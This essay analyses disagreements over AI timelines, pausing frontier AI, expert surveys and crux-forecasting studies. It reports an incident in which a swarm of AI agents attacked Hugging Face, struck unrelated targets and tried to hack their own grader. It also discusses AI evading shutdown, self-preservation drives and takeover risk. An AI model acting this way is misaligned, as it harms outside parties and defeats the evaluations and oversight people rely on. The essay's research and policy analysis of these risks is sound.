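Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher is 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives no date for AGI but worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (ones whose goals differ from what people intended) could take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor are in the bottom row because of their fifty-year forecast for human jobs.

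People with short timelines can therefore either support or oppose a pause. Four people are too few to show how common each combination is, and these four are unusual in writing long essays about AI policy. Some people may also hold the combination in the empty cell. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2060 could want a pause today if she thinks learning to control it will take fifty years.

The pattern also depends on the proposal. If the question were about slowing down instead of pausing, Amodei would join Lifland, and timelines would predict all four answers. If it were about mandatory outside testing, all four would say yes despite their different timelines.

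Some better-known people are harder to classify. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown in a post quoted in Mathur (2026), *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Neither statement includes a date for AGI. Hassabis gives a date of around 2028 or 2029 and supported Amodei's proposal, but his support for it doesn't show what he thinks of a pause.

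### The argument over pacing

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar flaws could build a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

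He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so using them to study *alignment* (making AI pursue the goals people intend) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, even someone who correctly predicted in 2023 everything AI would do by 2026 would have had no good reason to slow down in 2023.

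Zuckerberg replied that companies can slow down on their own when safety requires it. In the post Mathur quotes, he says users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause, so safety will become a selling point. Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further, saying AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

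Zuckerberg and Amodei partly agree. Both support outside evaluators, and Zuckerberg wants companies to put most of their computing power into products for people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. They disagree about whether a company's own incentives are enough. Zuckerberg's argument that they are works well for harm to customers, who can leave if an assistant ignores them, but less well for harm to outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, was the victim of OpenAI's agents and could not protect itself by switching to another chatbot. Liability helps with this, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

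In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises them as mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor, and authority for regulators to block models that lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security work, and says it fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

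Lifland responded the next day. He supports the risk assessments, the tests and the embedded evaluators, and thinks the waiting period is promising but too short. In his group's model, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the model had already failed to predict the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

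Lifland thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A pause now would provide more time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

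Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe the last of these. Public figures rarely state a crux so plainly, and this one concerns danger, not dates. Views about coordination also matter here, because Lifland's plan depends on a deal that Amodei may think unlikely. (Amodei does want the United States to seek coordination with China. Lifland infers from how little he says about it that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.)

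Other critics thought Amodei's proposal did far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström himself wants the driver to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but has doubts about much more capable ones.

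### Tools and agents

People arguing in public have reasons to simplify their views, so it helps to look at what experts say privately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

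Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers tended to follow two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field found these patterns by correlating the answers to different statements, which shows that the beliefs tend to go together but not that experts fall into two separate camps. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned.

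The less worried experts also knew less about AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew a lot about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

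Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains little of the scepticism, though Field suggests it may explain some. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of that correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and found no clear effect on opinions. This result gives little support to the unfamiliarity explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a year of study would do.

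Survey respondents were asked when we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it, so the question is closer to one about policy. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted AGI gave 1.8. Beliefs about control are therefore correlated with preferences about speed, but the survey data can't be used to compare the effect of these beliefs with that of timelines.

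The survey's closest question to a timeline was whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Answers to this depend on both when people expect AGI and what they think deserves worry. Industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics (2.93 against 3.18), but agreed more that the catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). If those differences are real, expecting AGI sooner doesn't always go with worrying more. But the groups were very small. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

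### Where podcast arguments part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to look for the premises behind disagreements about AI risk (*Why They Disagree*, 2026). The September 2026 revision of the study, first released in December 2025, covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The episodes are two- to three-hour conversations with researchers, executives and others.

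The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on society, then extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, claims about what causes what, value judgements and definitions. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to assume without stating. They then paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a *root* if it would remain after the speakers had settled their other differences.

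At every stage, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. On existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions and judged that 82% truly conflicted. The table gives the average share of root disagreements about each type of premise, next to the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it. Definitions make up the remainder.

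| Type of premise | Existential risk | Expected | Jobs | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Speakers disagreed more than one would expect about the future and about causes, and less about facts or values. About a third of the disagreements over AI's effect on human relationships were about values, because speakers differed over whether an artificial companion could provide a real relationship. That result is based on few conclusions and could be due to chance.

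These figures depend on the models' judgements. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but nobody reports a similar human check of the later stages, in which the models found contradictions and decided which were roots. For existential risk, both worker models found the same conflict in 74% of cases, and in 60% they also agreed on exactly where in the arguments it lay. They agreed on the type of 85% of the conflicts they had matched. This level of agreement is respectable, but the models could share a bias, such as a tendency to treat value judgements as predictions.

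Forecasts also cover more than timelines. Koçak and colleagues illustrate their method with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. One of the two men's three root disagreements is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements follow from it. This is a dispute about takeoff speed, which somewhat supports Cotra's view that speed matters more than the date of AGI. The other two root disagreements are whether good AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of recovering from technological mistakes applies when there is no second chance. People with identical forecasts of AI's capabilities could still disagree about both.

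The study is about risk, and values may matter more for policy. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. The models traced their disagreement to two causal questions and two value questions. One of the value questions was whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent policy action to help those it harms. This is only one pair, but it suggests that people who agree on what will happen can still disagree about what a government owes its citizens.

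### The same forecast with different values

The most obvious harm from delaying AI is that people die waiting for treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He still wants to slow down, but someone else with the same forecast might decide differently, depending on how much weight they give to people who don't exist yet.

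Suppose two advisers both expect AGI in 2028 and both think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a two-year delay would result in 40 million more deaths. One adviser counts only the 8 billion people alive now, while the other also counts 80 billion who might live later. The table shows how many lives each expects the delay to save, depending on how much the delay lowers the risk.

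| Effect of the delay on the risk | Counting only people alive now | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9.7% | 24 million saved, so oppose the delay | 264 million saved, so support it |
| From 10% to 7% | 240 million saved, so support the delay | 2.64 billion saved, so support it |

The adviser who counts only the living should accept a two-year delay whenever it cuts the risk by more than half a percentage point. If the delay cuts the risk by only 0.3 points, the advisers disagree about it, although they agree on the date and the danger. They would both support it if it cut the risk by three points. People who think an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei does, therefore don't need to care about distant generations to favour slowing down. Values make the most difference among people who think the danger is small or that researchers would waste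 the extra time.

The example treats all deaths alike, which is a value judgement. If AI could greatly extend healthy life, each person who died during the delay would lose many more years, and an elderly adviser might accept a large risk for a chance at those extra years. The example also assumes that people should maximise the expected number of lives. Someone who thinks no company has the right to impose more than a 1% chance of extinction would reject AGI in 2028 or 2030, because even 7% is far too high. She would want a pause until the risk was low enough, however many people died in the meantime.

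It is hard to tell how much of this divides the participants. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Both seem to want low risk, so their disagreement about how to achieve it probably matters more than any difference in risk tolerance. They may differ more over political values, since Amodei's first objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead. Zuckerberg instead emphasises spreading the benefits and power of AI broadly, not concentrating them in a few companies or governments, so he could see a slowdown agreed among the leading companies as a step in the wrong direction.

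Views on some value questions are largely unrelated to people's positions in the debate. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some present or future AIs may have welfare that we should care about, and respondents' answers had little to do with their other beliefs about AI.

### Plans that ignore the date

Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, dismisses most timeline updates because she thinks people have known for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close. She also thinks forecasts lead people to plan badly. In her view, people abandon a project that might achieve most in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster but usually worse one. They treat the median forecast for AGI as a deadline, when she thinks they should add up everything the project might achieve, including in the worlds where AGI comes late.

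A commenter who replied to Elmore agreed that people plan too much around a single year and should use the whole distribution, but denied that everyone already knows enough. The commenter said that most of the people who might make the most important decisions, including those in governments, don't expect dramatic AI within a decade, and that careful forecasting has made some of them take the subject seriously. Elmore answered that there is more than enough evidence to persuade the public without a statistical model, that elites will listen more once the public is worried, and that forecasts cause panic and invite people to quibble about dates. The commenter replied that a specific forecast can also help people who think disaster is vaguely inevitable, and that the models sometimes give later dates than the gossip at AI companies does.

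By the end they disagreed more about persuasion than about timelines. Elmore is right that nobody should have to redesign a law every time a company releases a model. But the events of 2026 count somewhat against her claim that forecasts rarely matter to decisions. Amodei says he came to favour slowing down partly because AI had started advancing much faster, though that speed doesn't explain why he and Lifland disagree. His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, so it's unclear whether the acceleration alone would have changed his mind.

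### Money and power

A cynic could explain most of the September dispute by self-interest alone. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Both would keep their lead if everyone slowed down, and both chief executives support slowing down. Meta is behind, and Barmann (2026) reads Zuckerberg's position in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* as an attempt to prevent any obstacle to Meta catching up. Nvidia sells AI chips. Some people thought Amodei's essay was marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale, and China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

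The theory fits these companies well, but Elon Musk and Hassabis also supported Amodei, and according to Alberto their companies are behind too. However, it is easy to state support or to call for everyone else to slow down. Amodei says that coordination would let companies take time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An action that costs a company money when its rivals do nothing would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delayed training run is a small example, but in February the company had dropped its promise to pause. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. Neither position obviously helps Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

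Interests could also affect policy views by changing what people believe. An executive whose fortune depends on releasing models may sincerely come to think that the models are easy to control. If this were the main source of disagreement, people's opinions about danger should depend heavily on where they work. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed only slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, by 0.3 points on the five-point scale. On a rough calculation from the published averages, type of job accounts for about a fifth of the spread in answers to that question. Nearly all of that comes from the few safety researchers, who may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried.

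## Testing cruxes with conditional forecasts

Even people who name a crux as plainly as Amodei did may be wrong about what would change their minds. Conditional forecasts are one way to check. A researcher asks people how likely they think some event is and what they would forecast about the disputed question if it happened, rather than asking for their reasons. A belief that someone brings up in every argument may turn out to have almost no effect on their forecast.

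Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a test of this kind that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023. A peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief Updating in AI-risk Debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not about a governance proposal. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

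### What an answer is worth

Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. Her forecast if it doesn't happen follows from arithmetic, because her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, have to average out at today's 20%:

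20% = 35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7%

She therefore sees a 35% chance of moving up by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of moving down by 4.3. The question's value of information for her is about 5.6 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues, who made up this example, measure the movement on a logarithmic scale, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. Their published values match a standard quantity from information theory, the expected fall in *entropy* (a measure of uncertainty):

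H(*P*) − [*c* × H(*P*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*P*₀)], where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*)

Here *P* is today's forecast, *c* is the chance of a yes, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the forecasts after a yes and a no. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question is worth 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the most she could learn. Even so, it would have been one of the better questions in the study for people worried about AI.

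The value of discrimination compares the gap between two people's forecasts before and after they learn the answer. It is negative if the answer would probably push them further apart. On the logarithmic scale, the gap measures how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other were right. Calculating the gap between forecasts *a* and *b* as (*a* − *b*) × log [*a*(1 − *b*) / *b*(1 − *a*)] reproduces the published results for the two pairs that Rosenberg and colleagues work through.

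Percentage points are easier to follow. In this example, two people disagree about both the catastrophe and the crux.

| | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if yes | 28% | 1.02% | 27.0 points |
| Catastrophe if no | 12% | 0.02% | 12.0 points |
| Catastrophe today | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points |

To find the expected gap, we need a single probability for a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The odds here are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then 25% of 27.0 plus 75% of 12.0, or about 15.7 points, so the answer should close about a fifth of the disagreement. (Simply averaging the two probabilities gives 30% and an expected gap of 16.5 points.)

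The two people would not both expect the gap to shrink this much. By the first person's probabilities it should average 19.5 points afterwards, hardly less than today, while by the second person's it should average 13.5. Most of the narrowing depends on the second person being right that a yes is unlikely, because the first would then usually have to come down to 12%. If they had agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap in points could not have shrunk at all, however important they both thought the question was. A low value of discrimination therefore doesn't show that a belief is unimportant to either person. The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring another measure, "counterpart credences", which estimates how far one group would move if the other group were right about how likely the crux is.

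Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an imaginary pair whose dispute is almost entirely about timing. The first gives extinction a 1% chance and the second 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove about 99% of their disagreement. If timelines explained nearly all disagreement about AI risk, real pairs should look something like this.

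### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

For its new study, the Institute recruited people with very different views on the risk from AI. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had disagreed widely about extinction and done little to persuade each other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. The researchers chose eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, including AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. They began their search for this second group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

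The two groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four.

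By the end, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The groups still didn't overlap, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

Forecasts moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and one participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research looked more achievable. These people had become more hopeful about the capacity to govern AI, which suggests that forecasts of risk already include assumptions about governance.

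Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups continued to disagree. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list close to the other side's own. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' list left out one notable argument made by concerned participants, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Much of the disagreement may come down to whether people treat survival or extinction as the default.

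An *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design and run a study together, also sometimes leaves people roughly where they started. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said it had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars were mostly discussing scientific theories that they could test with experiments, which nobody can do for claims about the year 2100.

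### Which questions mattered to whom

The table lists some of the most and least informative questions. The last two columns show each question's value of information for the median person in each group, as a share of the oracle's value.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Value (concerned) | Value (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
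| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
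| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

For both groups, the most informative event was a change of mind among people they already trusted. Participants might be deferring to these people, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take the change as a sign of important new evidence. This result doesn't help much in identifying which belief drives the disagreement, because the question doesn't specify what would have changed the trusted people's minds.

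The question about METR's findings did the most to bring the groups together. Counting two slightly different versions of it, it was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael, who were 22.7 points apart. Blake would hardly move whatever the answer, going from 0.2% to 0.22% after a yes. Yael would go from 22.9% to 30.5% after a yes and to 19.4% after a no. With a pooled 22% chance of a yes, the question should close 5.35% of the gap on the logarithmic scale, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points. Weighting the gap after each answer by that answer's probability gives about one point. The worked example above closes a fifth of the gap, about four times as much as this question, which is one of the best real ones.

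Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which no such finding appears by the end of 2030, which would somewhat reassure concerned people. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but sceptics thought it very unlikely. A testing organisation would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities outside the laboratory, so an incident such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question by itself.

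Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would have added ten points to his forecast because the finding implied a shorter timeline. Others would have felt slightly better because it would show that the tests could catch dangerous abilities by 2030.

The question closest to a timeline for transformative AI, which had a later deadline and isn't in the table, asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. For the concerned group, this was by far the most informative question, worth 8.93% of the oracle.

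But learning the answer would probably have pushed the two groups further apart. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, four thought it would make no difference, and eight, six of them in the concerned group, thought it would make one less likely. Some participants reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had found a way to control powerful AI. If the growth never came, as the sceptics expected, participants who reasoned this way would become more worried. Timelines clearly mattered to the concerned group's forecasts, but agreeing on them would not have made the participants agree about the danger.

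Participants spent only about ten minutes on each governance question. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing, compared with the sceptics' 10%, but the typical member of either group would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe if it did. People can therefore disagree sharply about governance capacity without this explaining why they disagree about risk, at least when the measure is as general as "testing". A pause looked more important. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 9% if governments enforced a pause and about 22% if they did not, while the sceptics' forecasts were 0.09% and 0.10%.

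These figures don't show how much safer participants thought a pause would make the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants also considered what else would probably be true in a world where the event happened. For example, governments that managed to enforce a pause would probably handle AI well in other ways too. Each figure is also a separate median, so two figures on the same row may come from different people.

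### Why both camps can claim the result

The study also included a survey about the longer term, which supports opposite answers to the question of whether timelines drive the disagreement.

People who doubt that AI timelines drive the disagreement can point to the forecasts for "powerful AI", which the survey defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Yet the groups' final forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 160. Since both groups already thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century, learning that it was certain to would have left their disagreement nearly as large.

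People who think timelines are decisive can point to a different date: the year, if any, by which participants expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' answer resembles Cotra's description of people who accept very capable AI but expect it to transform the world slowly.

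The groups' forecasts of a wider set of disasters caused by AI or its misuse also seem to differ mainly in timing. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first such disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
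| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each entry is a separate median.) Over a thousand years, the groups give fairly similar chances of something terrible happening, 40% and 30%. The concerned group thinks that if it happens, it will most likely be within the lifetimes of people now alive, while the sceptics spread the risk over many centuries.

Both camps' evidence is weaker than it looks. The groups' agreement on powerful AI concerns only whether it will arrive by 2100. Someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both answer 90%, so the groups may still have had very different timelines. Asking for a median year would have made the survey far more useful for this purpose.

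The sceptics' date of 2450 for AI displacing humans, however, reflects much more than a view about speed. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some expected AI to remain a tool, or people and other AI systems to keep it under control. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Someone who thinks researchers will solve alignment has a good reason to give a late date, but that reason is a belief about danger. Other sceptics did give reasons about speed. They expected robots to lag behind software, useful training data to run short, and a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars.

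Rosenberg and colleagues list three sources of disagreement besides the time until AI far surpasses humans. One is how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

Another possible crux is how hard it would be to kill everyone. Sceptics stressed that some people would survive almost anything, so the researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' forecast was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. The ratio between the forecasts is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, which suggests that the sceptics' point about survivors explains part of the disagreement. But the gap in percentage points is larger, so that point is far from the whole explanation.

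The last disagreement is about how well society will respond. One sceptic thought AI experts underestimated both how many safeguards people would build and how much an imperfect safeguard could help. Concerned participants thought competition would make companies careless and make coordination between countries harder.

Beneath these disagreements, the groups seemed to trust different kinds of argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and were wary of long chains of reasoning. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on such reasoning because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past itself. Another replied that this was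 probably the explanation, but that it is still a very bad sign for a complicated argument if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Both points seem fair, but the sceptics earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within a couple of years, so those records don't show who is better at forecasting the end of the century.

### From 22 people to a debate about policy

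The Institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group included people who work on AI, so the effect of their beliefs can't be separated from that of their training. The 121 pairs are combinations of the same 22 people, so they provide less evidence than 121 independent pairs would. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the ranking of many questions could be due to chance, although the ranking of the concerned group's top few was fairly robust.

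The forecasts also all date from 2023, and participants might answer differently after three more years of AI progress. Many of the questions will not resolve until 2030.

The 2030 deadline limited what any question could achieve, because seven years of news can resolve only some of the uncertainty about the following seventy. Sceptics also face a mathematical limit, since someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 1%. Nobody can add up the effects of the separate questions, because the events are related. If AI can evade shutdown, it probably also writes and deploys other AI, so learning both facts would close less of the gap than the two separate figures added together. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts given several answers at once, so the study can't show how much of the gap each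 belief accounts for.

The study's most serious limitation for AI governance is that it measured disagreement about risk, and people who disagree widely about risk may still want the same policy. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Another regarded 1% as a high risk. If many sceptics think like this, full agreement on the forecasts would change few votes on mandatory audits. A study of cruxes for governance would have to ask about a policy choice instead of catastrophe. For example, it could ask participants how likely they would be to support an audit law if METR found these dangerous abilities, and how likely if it did not.

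### Can one number express ignorance?

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a *Belief* of 1/6 that the next roll will be a star. At most four sides could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. These numbers measure different things, and they differ because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

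Lohn applies this to the two groups' initial probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. He describes a person's view with three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. The person's probability of catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Someone with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 knows everything relevant and would give a probability of 25%. Someone with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing but would give the same probability.

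The groups could therefore even have had the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe. A sceptic who assigns 0.0005 to the case for catastrophe, 0.4995 to the case against and 0.5 to what they don't know gives a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person who assigns 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gives 25%. They would disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, not a finding. He thinks the groups' stated arguments suggest that they did differ in how much evidence they saw for a catastrophe, since the concerned group was impressed by what more intelligent species have done to others.

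The objection also affects the value of information. Suppose years of research take someone from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 to 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The third number, her ignorance, has fallen to zero, but her probability is still 25%, so by the Institute's measure she has learned nothing. A legislator would probably think she had learned a great deal. Questions that seemed worthless in the 2023 study might have reduced people's ignorance in this way, but we can't tell from the forecasts alone.

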